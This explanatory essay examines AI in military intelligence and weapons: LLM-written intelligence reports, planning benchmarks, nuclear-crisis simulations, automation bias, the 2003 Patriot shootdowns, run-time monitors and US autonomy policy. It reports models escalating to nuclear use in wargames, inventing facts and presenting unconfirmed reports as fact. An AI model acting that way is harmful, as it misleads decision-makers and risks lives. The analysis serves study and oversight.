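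Alvaro Velasquez, who managed ANSR, defined trust as confidence in a system's ability to perform "an underspecified task" (DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023)). Most military orders are underspecified, but proving that a system will perform a task correctly requires a specification of that task.

Narrow guarantees are still useful. A weapon that cannot leave a marked area and disarms itself after an hour can do less damage when its target recognition fails. Engineers can also block strikes near listed coordinates, though this won't protect a hospital missing from the list.

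Even a limit that engineers can specify perfectly may be wrong in combat. A jet might have to dive below its altitude floor to escape a missile, and an enemy who learned that uncrewed jets always pull up at the same height could exploit this. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time monitors are sometimes inappropriate and that they do not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

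Hard limits can also work for office software. If an AI agent orders spare parts, a short program can add up its orders and block any that would take the day's spending above $10,000, whatever errors the agent makes. No such program can guarantee that an intelligence summary contains no false statements, because it would need the true facts to check the summary against.

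## Language models in intelligence analysis and military planning

Intelligence agencies often have to judge a report without knowing the facts. They do this partly by checking how the analyst reached the conclusion: which sources the report relies on, how good they are, and how sure the analyst is. Language models can now write such reports in seconds, and agencies can check those reports in the same way.

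### How the agencies use AI

The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the agency wants to build AI assistants into its analysts' software to flag trends, help draft key judgements and compare drafts with the agency's standards. Ellis said of the AI, "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," but drafting a key judgement usually requires some analysis. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

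Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further and says that no human took part in writing the report. Neither article identifies the report's subject, the model that wrote it, or the checks it went through before anyone relied on it. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has since said "we simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (quoted in DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

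Much less is public about the other agencies. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) lists the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the Defense Intelligence Agency among those reorganising to adopt AI faster. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's best-known use of AI is the image analysis it took over from Project Maven. None of these agencies seems to have published how often its models make mistakes or how often analysts reject their drafts, so outsiders have to rely on the agencies' written standards and on experiments with made-up crises.

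### What an intelligence judgement has to show

In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. Partly because of this failure, Congress ordered the agencies in 2004 to evaluate the quality of their analysis. The rules they now use are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.) The directive lists nine standards of "tradecraft", and four of them are especially hard on language models:

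- A report must describe its sources and anything that affects their quality, such as their age, their motives or possible deception.
- It must state how likely its main judgements are, in fixed terms. "Very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent, "likely" 55 to 80 per cent and "almost certain" 95 to 99 per cent.
- It must separate what the sources report from what the analyst assumes or concludes, and explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong.
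- It must consider other plausible explanations.

The directive also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so a model that hedged every sentence would fail its standards too.

### One paragraph against four standards

Suppose an analyst gives a language model three reports about a fictional missile brigade. A satellite image from 3 May shows twelve empty launcher shelters at its base. In an intercepted phone call, an unidentified man tells crews to pack for a month. An embassy reports that the brigade holds a month-long exercise near the border every May. The model writes:

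> The 4th Missile Brigade has moved twelve launchers to the border and will almost certainly attack this month. Satellite images confirm the move, and commanders have told crews to prepare for a long deployment. The brigade made the same move before its attack in 2019.

This text reads well but fails all four standards. The image shows empty shelters, which doesn't confirm a move to the border. The text refers to the unidentified man as "commanders". It also mentions a 2019 attack that appears in none of the three reports. The model may have learned about the attack in training or made it up, and the reader can't tell which.

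"Almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95 per cent. Suppose that before the image arrived, analysts put the chance of an attack this month at 10 per cent. They would expect to see empty shelters before an attack, but they would expect to see them in any other May as well. By Bayes' rule,

P(attack, given empty shelters) = (0.10 × 1) / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.10

So the image doesn't change the estimate at all, and the right term is "very unlikely".

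The paragraph also presents an assumption as a fact, since nobody has seen the launchers at the border. And it leaves out the obvious alternative, the annual exercise, although that was in the material the analyst supplied. A better version would be:

> An attack this month is very unlikely. The 4th Missile Brigade is very likely on an exercise near the border, which the embassy says it holds every May. A satellite image from 3 May shows twelve empty launcher shelters at the brigade's base. No image shows where the launchers are now, and we assume they went to the exercise area. An unidentified man told crews by phone to pack for a month, which fits either an exercise or an attack. Finding launchers outside the exercise area would make an attack more likely.

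A language model can write this version too, especially if its instructions include the directive. But it may write "very unlikely" without weighing the evidence, because reports of this kind often contain the phrase. Software can easily flag a sentence that has no source, but checking whether the stated probability follows from the sources is much harder.

### Why a true answer can still fail

Even if the brigade really did attack in 2019 after the same move, the model's sentence about it fails the standard, because the reader cannot tell it from an invented one. If 95 per cent of a model's statements are true, a report with 40 statements will contain two false ones on average. A reviewer who has the sources can look up each statement, but without them has to research all 40 from scratch.

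Readers also need the sources to judge how much evidence there is. Three statements may seem to support each other when all of them come from the same informant. Sources also sometimes turn out to be unreliable. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had invented his story. When an agency discovers that a source fabricated information, it has to find every report that used it, which is impossible if the reports don't list their sources.

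A cited source can be wrong, as the database errors behind the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, showed. A model can also cite a real document that doesn't support its claim, so someone has to open the document and check.

### Invented facts and missing ones

No public test seems to measure how often current language models invent facts in intelligence reports. People in this debate often quote HalluLens, a 2025 test of how often language models make things up, but its figures concern older models. The nearest evidence comes from military planning. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, ten fictional crises, each described in ten to twelve documents. The models had to write a mission analysis, in which a staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a solution.

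Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items for these crises, and another language model marked the answers. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. The benchmark also has a weighted score:

score = (weight of requirements met − weight of mistakes made) / total weight of requirements

A brief earns 9 points for meeting a critical requirement and loses 9 for a critical mistake. If the requirements for a crisis add up to 500 points, a brief that earns 300 and contains two critical mistakes scores (300 − 18) / 500, or 0.56. The best model averaged 0.57.

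About six in ten failures were omissions. In one crisis, for example, the documents named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 wrote "willing regional partners", which is accurate but doesn't help someone who has to arrange flights through those countries. Models met 58 per cent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer and 33 per cent when they had to infer it.

The study classified only 1.6 per cent of the failures as incorrect or unsupported content, though it left 28 per cent unclassified. This is weak evidence that models rarely invent things, because the marking model was not given the documents and could detect an invented fact only if it affected one of the experts' items. The models did worse on items that named specific mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. They made these mistakes in a little over a quarter of the cases where they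 could have, or about four times per brief. The rate was 44 per cent in the part of the brief that lists known facts. For an intelligence agency, unconfirmed reports presented as fact may be a more common problem than facts with no source at all.

Mistakes like these are easy to miss in confident prose. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), a research note in the CIA's journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight.

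MA-Bench has no briefs written by people, so nobody knows whether 62 per cent is better or worse than a human staff would do. The four trained planners who checked the marking split evenly on 26 of 190 items, so experts do not always agree on what deserves a pass. A content filter also cut off Claude Fable 5.1 in mid-sentence on nine briefs, all of them in two of the ten crises, so a staff that relied on it would have got almost nothing usable in those two.

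### People and machines planning the same battle

In a series of experiments in 2025 called DASH, the Air Force compared people with machines at writing courses of action, such as a plan for hitting a set of targets with the available aircraft and weapons. In the second experiment, people wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times as fast per plan. But some of the AI plans wouldn't have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). A general on the project said the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather.

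The U.S. Air Force's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". That can be true even if the software's plans were flawed, since the human plans may have had flaws as well. But people produce only a few plans to check, while two of the vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, though the Air Force says a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones, and an officer who spent a minute checking each solution would need 100 hours.

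In the third experiment, in the autumn of 2025, people took about 19 minutes and 48 per cent of their plans were viable, compared with 97 per cent of those from the best AI tool, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, explained some of the gap in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training, and one participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everybody received about 20 pages to read beforehand, and under pressure people forgot or misremembered much of it. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the data and text so that its software could use them.

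The 97 per cent figure is also the score of the best of several tools, and the published accounts don't give the other tools' scores or the number of plans. Picking the best tool after the test can overstate how good it is. For example, if six equally good tools each wrote 20 plans, and each plan had an 85 per cent chance of being viable, at least one tool would score 95 per cent or more by luck about seven times in ten.

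Ohlund said his team saw no invented facts, but the tools worked from a fixed package of data that people had checked, which makes invention less likely. It also isn't clear from the published accounts which tools used language models. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

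AI scored 97 per cent here and at most 62 per cent on MA-Bench, but the models, tasks and scoring all differed. The Air Force counted plans that would work, while MA-Bench measures how much of what a good staff should notice appears in the brief. A plan can work even if the analysis behind it left out a third of what mattered.

In practice, officers would use these tools as helpers. One participant in the third experiment called some of the outputs "80% solutions" and a good starting point. The useful comparison is therefore between people with the tool and the same people without it. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends such "uplift" studies. It found that only about 2 per cent of published AI benchmarking studies concern defence, and most of those deal with cyberattacks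 or biosecurity. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the DASH series continued in 2026.

### Advice in simulated crises

Researchers can judge a plan for an air strike by whether it would work. Experts can disagree about whether a government should threaten war, so researchers who test language models on such decisions measure what the models tend to advise and how consistently they advise it.

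*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the first well-known studies, which date from 2024 and used models that are now obsolete. Rivera and colleagues ran wargames between invented nations and found that most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Shrivastava and colleagues changed models' decisions just by rewording the prompt or running it again. CSIS later built a foreign-policy benchmark that used crisis scenarios to test whether models tended towards escalation or cooperation.

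Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and gave each version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The options appeared in a new random order each time.

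The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. This is a demanding test, because a model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would pass it on only 44 per cent of prompts (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). But such a model would give the same answer at least four times out of five on 84 per cent of prompts, and the real models did so on only 67 per cent. Their answers were therefore quite stable on some prompts and close to evenly split on others. On 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

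Some of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain, controls how random a model's output is. A lower temperature would make the answers more repeatable but not better. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when they advised North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when they advised the United States (10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some differences in the advice may be sensible. They had no human answers for comparison. The fixed options may also have distorted the results. When a smaller test added "none of the above", models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, often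 to combine options or attach conditions.

Every model in that benchmark recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) seems to show the opposite. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and chose both a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and Claude in 86 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

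GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a difference between models can't explain why its results differed. The way the researchers counted explains part of the difference. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of games of that length (1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28). The tasks probably explain the rest. Payne's models were playing to win against an opponent who kept escalating, while those in the benchmark read about a crisis and gave one piece of advice. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

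Payne's paper is inconsistent about the two games in which GPT-5.2 ended up in all-out nuclear war. The main text attributes the outcome to a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one, but footnotes describe all-out war as the model's own choice. With so few games, this discrepancy matters for anyone quoting the result.

The Air Force is interested in AI for its own wargames. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that a senior official predicted at the end of November 2026 that AI would transform them. Officers who play against a computer-run opponent that never backs down could wrongly conclude that real opponents won't either.

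### What the tools offer analysts

Fortune (2024) reported that American intelligence agencies feared being "smothered" by the growth of sensor data if they didn't adopt AI. William Burns, then the CIA's director, wrote that analysts needed models able to digest "mammoth amounts" of open and secret information. Speed also matters, because a missile warning is useless if it comes too late. One contractor, Rhombus, told Fortune that it alerts government customers, which it wouldn't name, to imminent North Korean launches.

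People make serious mistakes without AI, as shown by the Iraq estimate and the Air Force's experiment, in which only 48 per cent of the plans people produced were viable. A model might not have saved the Iraq estimate, since it could have summarised Curveball's inventions as fluently as anyone else's reports. But it could have helped by suggesting other explanations for the evidence. A model can draft five in a minute, while an analyst with a deadline may never get round to writing them. Bad suggestions waste little of the analyst's time if they are easy to recognise, but Pfaff warns that many wrong hypotheses from these models are convincing.

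A safer use of language models is to rank the day's reports so that analysts know what to read first, much as the launcher detector ranks objects in images. If the model invents a fact, it does little harm, because analysts read the original report and can cite it. The danger is that the model will rank important reports too low, and these may all be of the same unfamiliar kind. Analysts could look for them by reading a random sample of the low-ranked reports, but if 20 out of 9,000 were important, they would have to read about 450 to find each one.

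## When operators trust a system too much or too little

Suppose software ranks 9,000 reports for an analyst. An analyst who never samples the low-ranked ones is assuming that the software ranks them well, but reading all 9,000 gains nothing from the ranking. Calibrated trust is somewhere in between, and means relying on a system as much as its performance in the case at hand warrants.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, so a detector that finds 95 of 100 launchers in the desert does so whether or not its operators believe it. Operators' willingness to use a system may have little to do with its performance, since people use bad tools when ordered to and ignore good ones that are awkward to open. An operator with calibrated trust might accept the detector's alarms over desert and check every one over snow. A survey that asks soldiers whether they "trust AI" can't measure this calibration,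 because the right answer depends on the case.

If air-defence software reports an incoming missile, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Crew accepts the report | Crew rejects the report |
|---|---|---|
| **Software is right** | The crew shoots down a missile | Under-trust: the missile gets through, or the crew loses time rechecking |
| **Software is wrong** | Over-trust: the crew shoots down a friendly aircraft | The aircraft lands safely |

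Trusting a system too little can also kill civilians. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Accepting one wrong output doesn't prove that an operator has this bias. If a system is right 99 times in 100 and nothing distinguishes the one error, a sensible operator will accept it too.

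### When a human check makes things worse

Suppose an operator reviews a system's yes-or-no answers, catches half of its errors, and wrongly overrides 5 per cent of its correct answers. If the system alone is right in a share *a* of cases, then

team accuracy = 0.95 × *a* + 0.5 × (1 − *a*)

| System alone | System with operator |
|---|---|
| 70% | 81.5% |
| 80% | 86.0% |
| 90% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 92.8% |
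| 99% | 94.6% |

The operator reduces the number of errors until the system reaches about 91 per cent accuracy (0.5 / 0.55) and increases it after that. In 1,000 cases at 99 per cent accuracy, the operator corrects 5 of the system's 10 errors and introduces about 50 new ones. The operator is still worth having if the errors corrected are more than about ten times as bad as those introduced, as they might be if each error corrected would have killed an aircrew and each one introduced causes a delay of a few minutes.

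But the operator probably won't keep catching half of the errors as the system improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Army's Patriot system can fire at missiles automatically unless a person stops it. In 2003, its software identified targets using criteria that programmers had written, so the problem wasn't the kind of opacity found in neural networks.

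Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait fired at a British Tornado jet that had just begun its descent towards its base. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, and their screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

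The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how little information the battery's crew had. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. Nobody had loaded the simpler of the two identification codes that coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's equipment for answering the other had a fault, probably a loss of power that gave the airmen no warning. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered those from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, which made them broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land.

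Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, writes that the crew had less than ten seconds to act. The British inquiry's estimate of one minute is probably right, since its investigators had the wreckage, the flight recorder and American witnesses. Hawley's figure comes from a passage about ballistic missiles, which leave crews much less time than aircraft do.

Commanders then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before anything fired. On 2 April, interference produced a false ballistic-missile track near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that two batteries and a command centre all took it for a missile and became "increasingly confident" because of each other's reports. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the officer in charge ordered the launchers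 to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and a launcher fired at once. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on a Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In the official summary described by the Post, the command centre ordered the launch, so the two accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire.

### What the reviews blamed

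American investigators found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules and was not negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training covered generic threats more than false alarms.

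The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, thought that a largely automatic system and operators trained to trust it made sense against a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriots faced only nine missiles in a month, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles and stopped at least eight, but they also mistakenly shot down two aircraft. That was only one aircraft per 20,500 sorties, but it was 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American units. As with the launcher detector, a low error rate still led to a large share of mistakes because real targets were rare, and here they were even rarer.

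An Army board criticised training that consisted of "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little preparation. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, saw automation bias but mostly blamed developers, trainers and commanders. Tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training never covered this.

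Over-trust is hard to distinguish from obedience in the Kuwait case, because the crew had a warning on the screen, no identification reply, and rules that allowed them to fire. Kahn and colleagues would attribute such an error to the organisation rather than to an individual operator's automation bias if its procedures told personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warranted. People can also shoot down friendly aircraft without any clear sign of over-trust. After the cruiser Gettysburg hit a Navy F/A-18 in December 2024, investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", Task & Purpose reports.

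After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force went to the opposite extreme and forbade Patriot units to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a unit to get permission, so the order practically took Patriot out of the war. By luck, there were no more Iraqi missiles for it to stop.

### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They were told that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either extensively tested or still in training.

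People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more knowledge and experience, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that it peaked there because people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it.

This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because the curve includes every changed answer, even those changed from wrong to right. Participants also had good reason to take advice, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5.

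In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials analysed, against 9.0 per cent for the public. Cadets had done much better when practising the task (77 per cent correct against 52), but the gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Knowledge of AI made no measurable difference in that analysis. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show that West Point's training caused the gap.

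The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would be a great deal of under-trust. The figure is probably far too high. The study reports counting only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and random advice should have contradicted only about half of the first answers. But the cadets' percentages rest on 516 trials, nearly all of the roughly 524 easier rounds in which they received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 with advice). So the "rejections" seem to include cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer.

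Two other recent experiments suggest that people delegate poorly mostly because they misjudge how well an AI will perform. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people chose between an AI agent that worked from their past choices and one that worked from their written instructions. Many picked the agent that matched their preferences less well, although 82 per cent picked one they expected to do at least as well as the other. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate, while their general AI literacy had no reliable effect. Operators probably need to know a system's record on the kind of case they are handling more than they need to know how AI works in general.

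### In the Moment and the measurement of agreement

A track record is harder to compile for decisions with no agreed right answer. In March 2022 DARPA announced In the Moment, a programme on such decisions. It began with battlefield triage, in which medics choose whom to treat first when they can't treat everyone at once. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) describes the programme's aim as a numerical "alignment score" that would help establish appropriate trust.

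Researchers give a person scenarios in which each choice reflects more or less of some attribute, such as aversion to risk. They then set a language model to decide as someone with a given profile of attributes would. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) drew the attributes for an early set of scenarios from previous research and interviews with triage experts. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both hurt, the thief more seriously. The ordinary model treats the thief first. When set to give weight to what people deserve, the same model first treats the other patient, who has more "moral merit".

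In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied how agreement with a model relates to trust in it among 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. Each participant saw decisions from a model adjusted to be close to their own profile, one adjusted to be far from it, and an unadjusted one. Closer agreement was associated with higher trust, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so agreement accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust ratings (0.22² ≈ 0.05). When participants had to delegate to either the closely matched model or the unadjusted one, they chose the closely matched model 85 per cent of the time.

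In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) let 121 people choose among AI advisers on everyday moral dilemmas or reject them all. Participants rejected every adviser in only 12 per cent of choices when they were picking one to consult, compared with 38 per cent when the adviser would act on their behalf. The adviser they most often wanted to consult, in 40 per cent of choices, shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, so they weren't simply looking for agreement.

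The alignment score in McVay and colleagues' study measured a model's agreement with the participants themselves, not with an expert they trusted. One of the programme's attributes is how far a medic favours patients from the medic's own unit. A medic who does so will tend to trust a model that does the same, but a wounded soldier from another unit has no reason to trust it. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment, so there is a right answer for this attribute and for moral merit. A model that shares a medic's priorities can also misjudge how badly someone is bleeding.

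Agreement matters more where the rules leave a choice, such as whether to keep treating a patient or search for others. An officer who must answer for that decision can reasonably want a system that would decide the same way. But the programme's second phase, on cybersecurity, aims to raise the share of decisions that people delegate from 60 to 85 per cent, according to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026). A higher share is an improvement only if the system handles the extra decisions well. To measure calibrated trust, researchers would also have to count how often people rightly refused to delegate.

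### Training, confidence labels, delays and second opinions

The Army changed its Patriot training after 2003 to include incidents like the shootdowns and to teach operators how to question the system's classifications. In a 2006 test of new software and a larger control centre, however, mistaken shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley, who also thought the test crews were poorly prepared. In 2013, DOT&E still considered the training inadequate for complex engagements. Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer than before and that operators moved to other jobs before becoming proficient. These findings are a fair argument against short courses, but they give little indication of how well the long practice on difficult cases that he recommends would work.

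Displayed confidence did influence the West Point cadets, who changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and 4.6 per cent when it hadn't. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration. But the supposedly well-tested adviser was wrong just as often as the other, so cadets gained nothing by heeding the label. A label helps only if it matches performance, and the confidence that the Air Force's experimental target-recognition program reported did not match its performance.

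A forced delay would probably have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry concluded that the software would have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. If the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay might have let it kill the Patriot crew. Waiting is most useful when new evidence is likely to arrive, and some decisions leave no time for it. Delay is also a bigger drawback at the pace of targeting that American forces reached with Maven in Iran.

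A second review can miss an error even when it is meant to be independent. Three stations agreed before the F/A-18 was shot down, but they had influenced each other. A reviewer needs evidence that the first operator didn't have, such as a flight plan or a track from another kind of radar. The Defense Science Board found that the links to carry such information between Patriot and other air-defence systems were "simply not there".

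## Human control over weapons that choose targets

In Hawley's account of the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, an interceptor launched before the officer in charge could correct the mistake. The White House memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to watch how a system works and what results it produces, and to "take corrective action as needed". The definition sets no time limit, but a correction helps only if it comes before the harm. For example, the operator of a drone flying at its target at 50 metres per second might need 27 seconds to notice a problem, decide what to do and get a command through. The operator could call off the drone if the problem arose two kilometres from the target, which leaves 40 seconds, but not if it arose one kilometre away, which leaves 20.

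Controllability is different from human judgement before an attack, in which a person with enough information decides to use force. A gunner who studies a building for an hour before shelling it has exercised considerable judgement, but nobody can recall the shell once it is fired. If a guard can switch off an automatic gun but doesn't know what it is shooting at, the guard has control and hardly any judgement. The memorandum's definition of controllability doesn't require a person to do the monitoring, so software like the run-time monitor on the X-62A might satisfy it.

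### In, on and out of the loop

A human is "in the loop" if a weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. A human is "on the loop" if the weapon selects targets itself while a person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if the weapon selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the categories in Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons.

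The directive itself uses none of them. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that his Pentagon office deliberately omitted "in the loop" when it rewrote the directive in 2023. The phrase suggests that someone supervises each weapon continuously, which isn't true even of many ordinary weapons, such as a radar-guided missile after launch. It is also ambiguous, because a general who approves a mission and a pilot who fires a missile are in different loops. The department objects for similar reasons to "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners prefer. However, a 2022 policy review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions about using nuclear weapons.

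Officers have misunderstood the policy too. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said it required a human "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". But he was nearly right if the "decision cycle" includes the commander who approves the mission, and this ambiguity lends some support to Horowitz's complaint about such phrases.

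### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a certain model do not.

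Both types must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 American government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive neither defines the level nor names anyone to decide it. The second complaint is only partly fair, because three senior officials must check for appropriate judgement when they review a new autonomous weapon, though many weapons never go through that review.

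The directive's testing rules cover both types. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get an operator's input. When engineers change the software after the main operational test, testers must check that the safety features still work. The directive sets no pass mark. Its standard is that failures be reduced to "acceptable levels", and senior officials oversee work on minimum thresholds. Its definition of failure includes human error, problems in the interaction between operator and machine, jamming and decoys.

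An autonomous weapon also needs senior approval before formal development and before forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons, supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming weapons, and non-lethal systems such as jammers that act only on equipment are exempt. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need", though a recent law requires the department to tell Congress.

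The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon. It doesn't apply to cyber operations, mines, software that isn't part of a weapon, or agencies outside the department, such as the CIA. The review's effect is hard to judge. In 2023 the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic found that officials appeared never to have used it, and DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials would not say which weapons had gone through it.

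### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Horowitz said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) that one aim of the revision was clearer language. It also added a working group and a flowchart to help officials through the review. A comparison with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) turns up some changes of substance:

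| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing | "Ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | Give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
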